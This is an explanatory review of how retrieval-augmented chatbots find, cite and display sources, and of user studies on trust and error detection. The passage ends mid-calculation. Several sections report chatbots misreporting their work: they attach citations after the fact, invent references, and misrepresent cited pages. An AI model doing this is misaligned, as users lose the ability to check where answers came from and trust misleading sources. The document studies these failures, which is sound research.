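# User inspection and correction of retrieved context in retrieval-augmented chatbots

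## How a chatbot retrieves documents, and how retrieval fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection and gives the results, along with the user's question, to a language model, which writes the answer. The main attraction is that the model can answer from recent or private files that were never in its training data. Researchers at Meta AI introduced the original design in 2020. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) covers 128 highly cited studies of RAG available by May 2025. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 60% of the multi-part language-model systems in companies use some form of RAG.

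Some of these chatbots let users see the retrieved documents, judge them, and remove, add or edit them before the model answers again. How much this can help depends on why answers go wrong, and errors can arise at different steps between question and answer.

The workplace question "What has been done in marketing?" can illustrate those steps. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave it to participants in a study of a prototype workplace chatbot that shows a picture of its document collection beside the chat. The collection held around 10,000 synthetic emails, files, calendar events and chat messages from a fictitious company that sells AI companions and has about 1,000 employees. Duplicates and contradictions were left in because real company data has them.

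### From question to answer

Before a user asks a question, the software splits each document into passages, the pieces that it will index, retrieve and give to the model. Where it splits a document can affect whether the search finds the right passage. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage that gave the reason said "the country" instead of "the Philippines", so the search scored it low and left it out. The search could miss a page of campaign results in the same way if the page's heading, "Marketing", ended up in the previous passage.

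Next, an embedding model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The lists are long: the OpenAI model in the benchmark *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) produces 3,072 numbers per text. When the employee types the question, the same model embeds the question too, and the software compares it with the passages. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a question q and a passage p,

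cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the marketing question's embedding were (1, 2, 2), with length 3. A plan for next year's marketing has the embedding (4, 4, 7), with length 9. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 + 8 + 14 = 26, and dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 26/27, or about 0.96. A report on last spring's product launch, which never uses the word "marketing", has the embedding (6, 3, 2), with length 7, and a similarity of 16/21, or about 0.76. Doubling every number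 in the report's embedding would not change its similarity, because only direction counts. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) attributes the measure's popularity to this, since an embedding's length may reflect word frequency or a quirk of the model rather than meaning. With these scores, the plan ranks above the report, even though the employee asked what *has been done* and the report describes something the company did.

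Many systems run a keyword search alongside the embedding search. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, with diminishing credit for repetition and a correction for passage length. It is good at matching exact names and codes, which embeddings can represent too vaguely, while embeddings are good at matching paraphrases. Software often merges the two result lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and gives a passage 1/(c + rank) for each list it appears in, with the constant c commonly set to 60. An email that ranks tenth by embedding and second by keyword gets 1/70 + 1/62, about 0.030. The top passage of the embedding list, if the keyword search missed it, gets only 1/61, about 0.016. If each list held only five passages, the email would lose its credit from the embedding search and fall behind that passage, so the lists have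 to be longer than the final selection. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a system that searches for software tools by the same method and fetches 15 candidates from each list to keep five.

Most search products now recommend this combination by default, according to a survey of their documentation in *The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026). *PILLAR* (2026) cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic that adding BM25 to embeddings cut the rate of failed retrievals from 3.7% to 2.9%, and cautions that many simple systems still use embeddings alone. The gain is an average across questions. On seven datasets, Chauhan and Agarwal found that even the best fusion method ranked relevant documents lower than the better of its two component searches on 13 to 48% of questions, depending on the dataset. When a user notices that a good document is missing,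 the keyword search or the embedding search alone might have ranked it near the top.

A second model, the reranker, may then read the question together with each candidate and reorder the list. The software keeps the top k passages and discards the rest. One research competition entry, *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), fuses its lists into 200 candidates, reranks 100 and keeps ten. Those ten are the retrieved context, which means every passage the model receives for an answer, whether or not the answer cites it. If the launch report ranked eleventh, the model would not receive it.

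The last steps are simple. The software joins the question and the passages into one prompt, and the model generates text from it. In VizCopilot the passages sit in a block directly after the developer's standing instructions. The chatbot fills that block when the user sends the first question and leaves it alone for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it, so a poor first search also spoils the follow-up questions. (In agentic retrieval the model itself plans and repeats searches and decides which results to keep.)

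### Retrieved, cited and influential passages

An answer to the marketing question might carry three source links. These may not be the documents the answer came from, although interfaces encourage users to assume they are. The retrieved set is all ten passages in the prompt. The cited set is the passages from those ten that the model attached to its sentences. The influential set is the passages without which the answer would have been different. The interface doesn't list the influential set, and finding it requires an experiment, such as removing one passage and asking the question again (a leave-one-out test).

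A chatbot's citations don't reliably show which passages influenced its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the passage supports the sentence, from a faithful one, where the model used the passage to produce the sentence. A model can write an answer from what it learned in training and then attach whichever passage seems to fit, which the paper calls post-rationalization. To test for this, the researchers copied statements from the model's answers into unrelated documents and asked the same question again. The model, Command R+, cited the altered documents in 116 of 936 cases, about 12%.

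Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller open model and tighter controls. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the cartoon, though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. The same thing happened for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. These rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, because the models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and the prompt forced exactly one citation per sentence. A citation that moves to four pasted words was weak evidence of where the answer came from, but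 the test doesn't show where the answer did come from.

A retrieved document can also influence an answer without being cited. For example, next year's marketing plan could lead the model to describe the spring launch as "upcoming" even if the answer doesn't cite the plan. Someone who checks only the three cited links would never open it.

### What goes wrong, and what a different context repairs

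The simplest failure is a missing document. *ModernBERT + ColBERT* (2025), a paper on medical retrieval, states that a model cannot answer correctly from evidence that the search never returned. The model might know a public fact from training, but it will not know what a private company did last spring. If the launch report is in the collection, the user can fix the problem by adding it to the context, provided that they know or can discover that it exists. The search request can also be at fault. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) distinguishes a sound request that fails to retrieve the evidence from one that is too vague or aimed at the wrong thing. In the second case, rewording the question may help more than picking files by hand. Other knowledge was never written down. Xu and colleagues point out that specialists often carry in their heads why a table has the columns it has, or what an anomaly in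 it means. Users can't add this knowledge by selecting existing documents, but they can type it in.

Irrelevant documents do more harm when they look relevant. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which entirely unrelated text misled models less than passages on the right topic that lacked the answer or gave a wrong one. In an example from Leung and colleagues, a question about a company's stock exchange brought back passages that mentioned New York for other reasons. The model answered "The New York Stock Exchange", although the collection held no answer. Removing such passages takes away the misleading text, but the model still has to respond correctly with "unable to answer".

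Outdated and conflicting documents are harder for software to catch, because an old budget resembles the question as closely as the new one. In the benchmark *HoH* (2025), searches returned outdated documents more than half the time, and these damaged answers far more than merely distracting passages did. How often this happens in working systems is uncertain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes 7.4% of failures to outdated documents and 7.8% to contradictions between documents, but it compiled those shares from more than 150 papers on very different systems, so they are rough at best. An employee who knows that the March budget replaced the January one can repair the answer by removing the January one. But the file stays in the collection, so the next colleague who asks may get it again.

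In the remaining kind of failure, the model misreads a correct document, and changing the context mostly does not help. Leung and colleagues report that a model placed December 2021 before October 2021, an error that swapping documents would not fix. In a borderline case, VizCopilot treated different employees with the same name as one person when participants asked "Who is Liam Johnson?", although the context looked right. Restricting the context to one Liam Johnson's files would probably avoid the confusion, but the user would have to sort the files first.

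Leung and colleagues provide the best available numbers on how common each type of failure is. They tested a RAG system on about 3,100 English questions from finance, law and medicine, found 832 wrong answers, and had a language model sort the errors by cause. They then split the documents at sentence boundaries, gave the answering model more passages, and repeated the test.

| Cause of error | Before | After |
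|---|---|---|
| Passage cut off from the context it needs | 207 | 78 |
| Relevant passage not retrieved | 229 | 122 |
| Relevant passage retrieved, then ranked too low | 53 | 28 |
| Model misinterpreted the passages | 178 | 164 |
| Model invented content | 34 | 53 |
| All errors, including other causes | 832 | 534 |

Better context removed more than half of the errors in the first row and nearly half in the next two. Misinterpretation errors barely changed. Invented content increased, perhaps because questions that had failed for lack of evidence now had it and failed at a later stage. These categories are unreliable, since human annotators agreed with the automatic verdict on which stage had failed in only 57.8% of cases, and the automatic method too readily attributed errors to the model. The results also come from developers changing a whole system, not from one person correcting one answer.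 Still, *FAIR-RAG* (2025) found a similar split in a different system. Of the 200 errors it examined, 32.5% came from failed retrieval and 31.0% from a model that had the right evidence and still answered badly.

Even specialists find it difficult to tell from a single wrong answer whether retrieval or generation failed, as Hagen, Mothe and colleagues noted in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* after a research seminar in September 2025. A user who can open the retrieved context can make a rough check by looking for the right answer in the passages. If it is missing, changing the passages is worth a try. If it is stated plainly and the model still got it wrong, selecting new passages will probably lead to the same problem, and the user does better to take the answer from the document.

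### Similarity, relevance and what the user meant

Cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are, but a text can be very similar to a question without helping to answer it. *SlimRAG* (2025) gives the example "What is the gender of this waiter?" The word closest to "waiter" by embedding is "waitress", which is unhelpful or even misleading, while "male", which would answer the question, is further away. Specialist vocabulary makes the problem worse, since general embedding models may not capture the distinctions that experts in a field draw, as *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) observes. *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) also cites earlier work showing that cosine values can depend arbitrarily on how the embedding model was trained, so a score of "0.82" displayed beside a document does not mean that the document is 82% relevant.

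Better embeddings and rerankers can narrow this gap but not close it. A new employee who wants the department's history and a manager who needs last quarter's campaigns for a board meeting could both ask, "What has been done in marketing?" The search returns the same passages to both because their words are identical. For at least one of them, this produces a context misalignment, which is a mismatch between the retrieved context and what the person meant to ask about. A clarifying question or the manager's calendar could provide the missing information. Without it, only the manager knows which documents fit. However, Hagen and colleagues list users among the sources of uncertainty in RAG, because people make vague requests and sometimes do not yet know what they are looking for. The manager can judge what the question was for but may still be wrong about facts, such as which budget is current.

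Lee and colleagues call the resulting answers "irrelevantly right" because they are plausible but miss the user's actual intent. An accurate, correctly cited summary of next year's marketing plan would be an example if the user wanted something else. Leung and colleagues place only 14 of their 832 errors in a similar category, factual answers that do not address the question. That figure is weak evidence about workplaces, because benchmark questions come with a reference answer and so their meaning doesn't depend on something only the asker knows.

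Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and the summary of the plan is wrong for the manager even though its sentences are true. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. In the first run by Leung and colleagues, about 73% of answers were correct, so a user who accepted everything would have accepted the wrong 27% too, while rejecting everything would have avoided overreliance but discarded all the correct answers. Appropriate reliance is hard with irrelevantly right answers because a user who takes the ordinary precaution of following a citation to see whether it supports the sentence will find no problem. The manager has to notice that the launch report is absent, and a list of cited sources does not show absent documents.

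## Showing users the sources behind an answer

Suppose the manager who asked "What has been done in marketing?" gets a summary of next year's plan with three source links below it. How easily the manager can notice the mistake depends on what the interface shows. Commercial chatbots mostly offer links, numbered citations and short previews, while some research prototypes match each claim in the answer to evidence or show all the text the model received.

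### What each display lets a user check

The simplest display is a list of links under the answer, usually with titles or site names. The manager might notice from the titles that all three documents are plans and none is a report. But the list does not show which document supports which sentence, so checking one budget figure could mean reading all three. The list also omits uncited documents, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the citations of web-search chatbots as a complete record of the search. A list of links also cannot show what a different search would have found. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found only 24–25% overlap between the 100 web domains that OpenAI's search chatbot drew on most and those of ordinary Google Search.

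Numbered citations attach a source to a particular sentence. The manager can open the document cited for the budget figure and check whether the figure is there. If it is, the citation is correct, though not necessarily faithful. If a sentence has no number, the user can't tell whether any source supports it. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) points out that a model that gets an answer wrong can get the citation wrong in the same way. A citation doesn't help users notice the mistake if they take its presence as evidence that the answer is right.

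Some interfaces, such as the research tool Elicit, quote the source text beside the answer. Users don't have to search a long document for the relevant lines, and they can easily spot a miscopied figure. But they can't see the rest of the document, including any heading or later paragraph that changes the quotation's meaning. They also can't tell how the software chose the quotation. For the experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search of the source article, using the finished answer as part of the query, and displayed the three best-matching paragraphs. Passages found this way can confirm or contradict an answer, but the model may not have used them to write it.

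*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that compares a chatbot's answer with research papers claim by claim. In advance, a language model splits every paragraph of the papers into claims that a reader could check one at a time, and the software links each claim to the sentences in the paper that most resemble it. When the chatbot answers a question, a model splits the answer into claims in the same way. The software then selects the paper claims relevant to the question and matches them with answer claims that mean the same thing. Teal cards show the relevant paper claims that the answer includes, red cards show those it omits, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

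The red cards point to material missing from the answer, which citations can't do. The manager might see a red card about the spring launch if the launch report were in the prepared set, but a document outside the set would produce no card. The software can also miss claims in the documents it has. In the researchers' tests, it found 88% of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts, and 62% of those in a second dataset, whose reference claims came from another language model. An answer with no red cards may therefore still be incomplete.

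The fullest display shows the user the whole retrieved context, as prototypes such as VizCopilot do. The manager could then read the uncited passages too. But ten passages take longer to read than three links, and the display does not mark which passages influenced the answer. If the launch report ranked eleventh, even this display would leave it out, and the manager would have to find it in the collection.

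### References in nine chatbots

Commercial chatbots vary a good deal in how they display references and in the references they give. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots the same 30 questions in the first week of July 2025. The questions covered sports, politics, geography, science and literature, and ranged from simple facts to causes and hypothetical cases. The 270 answers contained 1,517 references, an average of 5.6 per answer.

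All nine chatbots placed references within the text of the answer. Six also used a sidebar, five a list at the end, and two a list at the top. Every system let users click on references, and seven let them preview references by hovering. Only three let users highlight text to cite or quote it.

The researchers scored the quality of each reference from 1 to 4 on the five criteria of the CRAAP test, a standard checklist for judging sources: currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose (meaning objectivity). The maximum total was 20. One researcher scored the references and settled the results with the other. Invented references and dead links received the lowest score for relevance and accuracy. ChatGPT and Claude had the highest average total, 15.48, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. The best and worst systems varied by criterion.

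| Criterion | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | ChatGPT, 3.39 | Hunyuan-TurboS, 1.76 |
| Relevance | Claude, 3.52 | Qwen, 2.03 |
| Authority | DeepSeek, 3.27 | Mistral, 2.36 |
| Accuracy | ChatGPT, 3.25 | Qwen, 2.27 |
| Purpose | Claude and Gemini, 3.12 | Qwen, 2.21 |

Qwen came last on three criteria but second on authority, with a score of 3.22. Someone who judged its references by publisher names would have thought well of them. The scoring method may partly explain this, because the researchers rated an invented reference's authority from whatever details it gave, and an invented article can carry a respected journal's name.

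The researchers also repeated each question five times in fresh chats to see whether the number of references stayed the same. Claude gave ten every time, which they attributed to a fixed setting. ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and Hunyuan-TurboS 4.0, both with little variation. DeepSeek averaged 2.1 and varied the most. These figures only count references, so a chatbot could give ten different ones each time and still be rated perfectly consistent. The models tested, such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

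A chatbot can cite a good source and still misreport it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in newer models and on a much larger scale. They sent 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and compared 761,495 citations with the pages' text. In 30.6% of cases the sentence misrepresented its source, usually because the page did not contain the claim. In 27.1% the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question.

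The two faults tended to occur in different models. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. The figures for Claude Haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. A user who sees only a list of links could spot the blogs in Claude Haiku's answers, but would find GPT-5's list reassuring. The user would have to read the cited page, or an accurate quotation from it, to notice that GPT-5 had misrepresented it.

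The exact rates are uncertain. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, made all the judgments, although it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200. The researchers could download only 58% of the cited addresses. They argue that the true failure rates are higher, because forums often blocked the download and are more likely to be poor sources. But if a download missed the part of a page that a claim came from, the claim would have counted against the model being tested.

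### How often people open sources

Studies of source displays measure three outcomes: stated trust, which people report in a questionnaire; clicks and hovers on sources; and detected errors, which are the wrong answers that people reject. These outcomes can change independently. Someone might distrust a chatbot but use its text anyway because a deadline is close, or open a source and misread it. Someone else might reject a wrong answer without opening a source because the answer contradicts itself. More trust is an improvement only when the answers are reliable, so a study that measures only trust or clicks can't establish that a display helps people catch mistakes.

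In ordinary use, people rarely click on cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used records from a panel of Google users to study AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of some results pages. Only 1% of visits to pages with a summary led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Many of these searches were probably too trivial to be worth checking, so we can't infer from the 1% how people behave when a mistake would be costly.

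People also rarely click on references when a researcher asks them to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use all nine chatbots and evaluate the answers, but didn't mention the references to them. Hover and click rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems reliably, but larger studies also found that people rarely click.

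*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a source in any of the four tasks that offered them, while 45 clicked in all four. Participants opened a source in about 26% of the tasks where they could. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, the rate was 64%. People may check sources more when they know a researcher is watching.

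The position of the sources affects how people interact with them, as He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, found with 394 participants in the United States. Each participant used a chatbot with web search to write a short essay on social media regulation, gene editing or universal health care. One group saw no sources. The other four groups saw the same details of each source (title, website and a snippet of text) in different places:

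| Display | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|
| List that the user had to expand | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appeared on hovering over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| Visible list at the end of the answer | 26.7 | Infrequent |
| Visible sidebar lined up with the citations | 24.0 | Infrequent |

Keeping the sources visible produced at least about five times as many hovers, but some may have been accidental, since a cursor can easily cross a large card on its way elsewhere. The hover card led to the fewest clicks, perhaps because people learned enough from the snippet. A low click count could mean that the display worked well, or that people settled for a snippet when they needed the whole page.

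Citation click counts also miss checking that happens elsewhere, such as a search in another browser tab. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States for *When Should I Trust This?*. Most said they verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking for information elsewhere and by inspecting sources. Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* also turned to search engines. However, people may overstate how often they check, and "at least some of the time" could mean very seldom.

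### Trust and what people do with it

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with information about sources, a marker of the model's confidence, or neither. Both additions had small effects on how people perceived the answer, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether it was correct. Participants were sceptical of medical answers whatever accompanied them. First impressions matter in practice because users often never learn whether an answer was correct.

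He and Liu also asked participants how their knowledge and opinions had changed. People with the sidebar moved further towards agreement with the claims about their topic than people who saw no sources. People with the sidebar or the visible list at the end also reported smaller gains in knowledge when answers had few citations, but this disadvantage shrank as citations increased. The topics were political and ethical questions without a correct answer, and the researchers had not yet analyzed the essays, so the study doesn't show whether people in the sidebar group had good reason to agree or were just impressed by seeing sources.

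*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that citations raised stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random.

PaperTrail had the opposite effect on trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested it with 26 NASA researchers, each of whom edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a simpler interface that showed the exact source text when they clicked on a highlighted sentence.

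Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), with an effect size of d = 0.44, somewhat less than half a standard deviation. To see whether participants acted on their doubts, the researchers measured how much of the draft they left alone:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / words in the longer version)

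The formula ignores common words such as "the". If a draft had 200 other words and a participant replaced 50 of them, reliance would be 1 − 50/200, or 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.313).

The study had 26 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect on reliance, and its conditions made such an effect less likely. The researchers asked participants to aim for about 20 minutes per task, and new answers took around 90 seconds to arrive. One participant reported depending on the AI more because time was short. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable (4.48 versus 5.05), and some found it cluttered on a small laptop. They clicked on it more often, about 12 times versus 8, but this difference was not significant either. The researchers note that the extra clicks could reflect careful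 exploration or confusion about where to find things.

Another weakness of the reliance measure is that it counts edits regardless of their quality. A participant who corrected the single false sentence in a draft would score almost the same as one who changed nothing. The study didn't score whether participants fixed errors or added the claims on the red cards. It supports the conclusion that detailed evidence makes researchers more cautious about a model, but it doesn't show whether this evidence helps them find mistakes or omissions.

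### Catching wrong answers

To measure how often users detect errors, researchers need to ask questions with known answers and show users some wrong answers. Kim and colleagues gave each of their 308 participants eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time, and then gave their own. Theta's answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

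| Shown with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation led to more appropriate reliance, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones. But about 68% of participants still followed Theta when it was wrong and provided sources. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers probably sounded more plausible than they would in everyday use.

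Sources alone did best at preventing overreliance, but they don't necessarily produce the most correct answers overall. If the percentages in the table held for a better chatbot, adding an explanation to the sources would lead to more correct final answers whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, about 74% of final answers would be correct with both and 69% with sources alone. However, users shown both would also accept more of the chatbot's mistakes, and in medicine or law the extra correct answers may not justify that.

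When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of clicking. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which the citation audits suggest users can't take for granted. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, though most of those answers were wrong.

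Some errors were visible without any source. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers found these contradictions by chance instead of planting them, so other features of those three questions might explain some of the difference.

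Irons and colleagues compared three ways of presenting evidence. Their 162 participants, in three groups of 54, checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened species, such as a study's location or main finding. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three retrieved paragraphs, and the third saw a language model's explanation.

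| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Reported workload (0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Showing passages instead of the full article saved about 13 seconds per judgment and made the task feel easier. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the explanation group accepted far more than 70% of the answers, though only 70% were right, and it caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

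The averages in the table are enough to estimate the size of that difference. Accepting a right answer raises acceptance and accuracy equally, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong answers. If f is the share of wrong answers that a group accepted, then

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3f − 0.3(1 − f) = 0.6f − 0.3

For the explanation group, 0.865 − 0.808 gives an f of about 0.60, so the group caught only about 40% of the errors. By the same calculation, the full-article group caught about 74% and the passage group 81%. Overall accuracy was similar because the groups that caught more errors also wrongly rejected more right answers, about 16% with the passages, 9% with the full article and 2% with explanations. People in the passage group may have rejected an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it.

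Passages were less clearly a good substitute for the full article when the answer was a list or a summary drawn from several parts of it. For these answers, the full article led to significantly better judgments than explanations did, and passages fell in between. The difference between passages and the full article could have been due to chance (p = 0.08), and the researchers had not planned this comparison. Still, a similar difference would be plausible for the marketing question, since a summary of a year's campaigns can depend on far more text than three paragraphs.

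Two features of the design limit how far these results generalize. The researchers prompted the explaining model to justify the answer even when the answer was wrong, though its explanations sometimes contradicted the answer anyway. Explanations that gave the case for and against the answer might mislead people less. The researchers also discarded articles for which participants mostly hadn't opened the evidence, so the experiment measures how well people check an answer once they open the evidence. The click studies suggest that many users wouldn't open it.

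Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians working in dermatology each answer 16 multiple-choice questions unaided. The physicians then saw the answer from CORA, a chatbot with agentic retrieval, and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own. The interface highlighted sentences relevant to the question and hid the sources' names. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

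When physicians had started with a wrong answer and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. Seeing support was harmful when CORA was wrong. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought a passage supported it. In the other 15 of those 23 cases, they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one even though they had read the passages, as the task required. A passage can describe the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

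The study directly measured whether physicians detected errors, but it can't show that the citations caused them to miss any. The researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the result for wrong answers is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers propose an experiment to separate these explanations, which would pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, contradicts them or merely concerns the same topic, and with no citations at all.

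## Topic models and maps of a document collection

The manager who asked about marketing would have to search through 10,000 emails and files to find the missing launch report, which is too many to read to check one answer. A document map lets users look over the collection without reading every document. It shows each document as a mark, placed by topic or similarity, and can include documents that the search missed. VizCopilot's map is a treemap, a large rectangle divided into smaller ones. To draw a map, the software first has to work out which documents belong together. It usually uses a topic model, which sorts a collection into groups of related documents and describes each group by words or a label.

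### Topics from word counts

Older topic models start by counting words and ignore the order in which they appear. The best known are latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Both treat a topic as a set of weights on words and a document as a mixture of topics. NMF can be written in one line:

X ≈ VH

X is a table of word counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document. V records how strongly each word belongs to each topic, and H records how much of each topic a document contains. The software looks for a V and an H, both without negative numbers, whose product is as close as possible to X.

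Suppose a "campaigns" topic has weights of 10 for "campaign", 5 for "launch" and 0 for "budget", while a "finance" topic has weights of 0, 0 and 10 for the same words. A report that is 0.7 campaigns and 0.3 finance should contain "campaign" 7 times, "launch" 3.5 times and "budget" 3 times. If the actual counts are 7, 4 and 3, the mixture describes the report well.

The mathematics of topic models works better than the way their results are presented. Software usually shows a topic as its ten highest-weighted words. Kardos, Enevoldsen and Nielbo (2025) criticize this in *topicwizard* as a limited and biased picture of the topic. The words may also mean nothing to the reader. For *TopicViz*, Eisenstein, Chau and colleagues (2011) trained a model on 15,032 computational linguistics papers, and three of the four most relevant words for one topic were "muc", "muc-6" and "muc-7". Specialists recognize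 these as the names of shared research tasks, but the people who most need a map would not.

Word counts also don't distinguish between a word's different meanings. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who adds "apple" to a technology topic when the documents use the word for the fruit, which fills the topic with material about fruit.

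### From embeddings to labelled clusters

Topic models can also start from the embeddings that chatbots use for search, which reflect meaning rather than shared words. *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a widely used method that groups documents by their embeddings and uses word counts only to describe the groups.

The software first embeds each document as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. With that many dimensions, a document's nearest neighbour may be hardly nearer than its farthest, which makes it harder to group the embeddings directly. BERTopic therefore reduces the number of dimensions with a method called UMAP, which finds each document's closest neighbours and then searches for an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps those neighbours close. Clustering can use five or ten dimensions, but a picture on a screen needs two, so the software may have to reduce the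 embeddings twice.

Next, a clustering method called HDBSCAN looks for regions where documents are close together. In effect, it gradually raises a distance limit from near zero and links documents that are closer together than the limit. Tight groups form first, then grow and eventually merge. HDBSCAN keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of limits. It can find both a dense cluster of nearly identical invoices and a looser one of strategy memos. A setting determines the minimum cluster size. Documents that don't fit into any cluster are treated as outliers, which keeps them from distorting the topics.

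To find typical words, BERTopic joins all the documents in a cluster into one long text. It then gives each word t in cluster c a weight:

W(t,c) = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A/f(t))

Here tf(t,c) is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, f(t) is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor gives more weight to words that are frequent in the cluster, and the second reduces the weight of words that are frequent across all clusters.

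Take a collection with 20 clusters that average 10,000 words each, including a marketing cluster of exactly that length. "Company" occurs 200 times in the marketing cluster and 4,000 times overall, so it is no more common there than elsewhere. "Campaign" occurs only 90 times in the cluster, but 120 times overall. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

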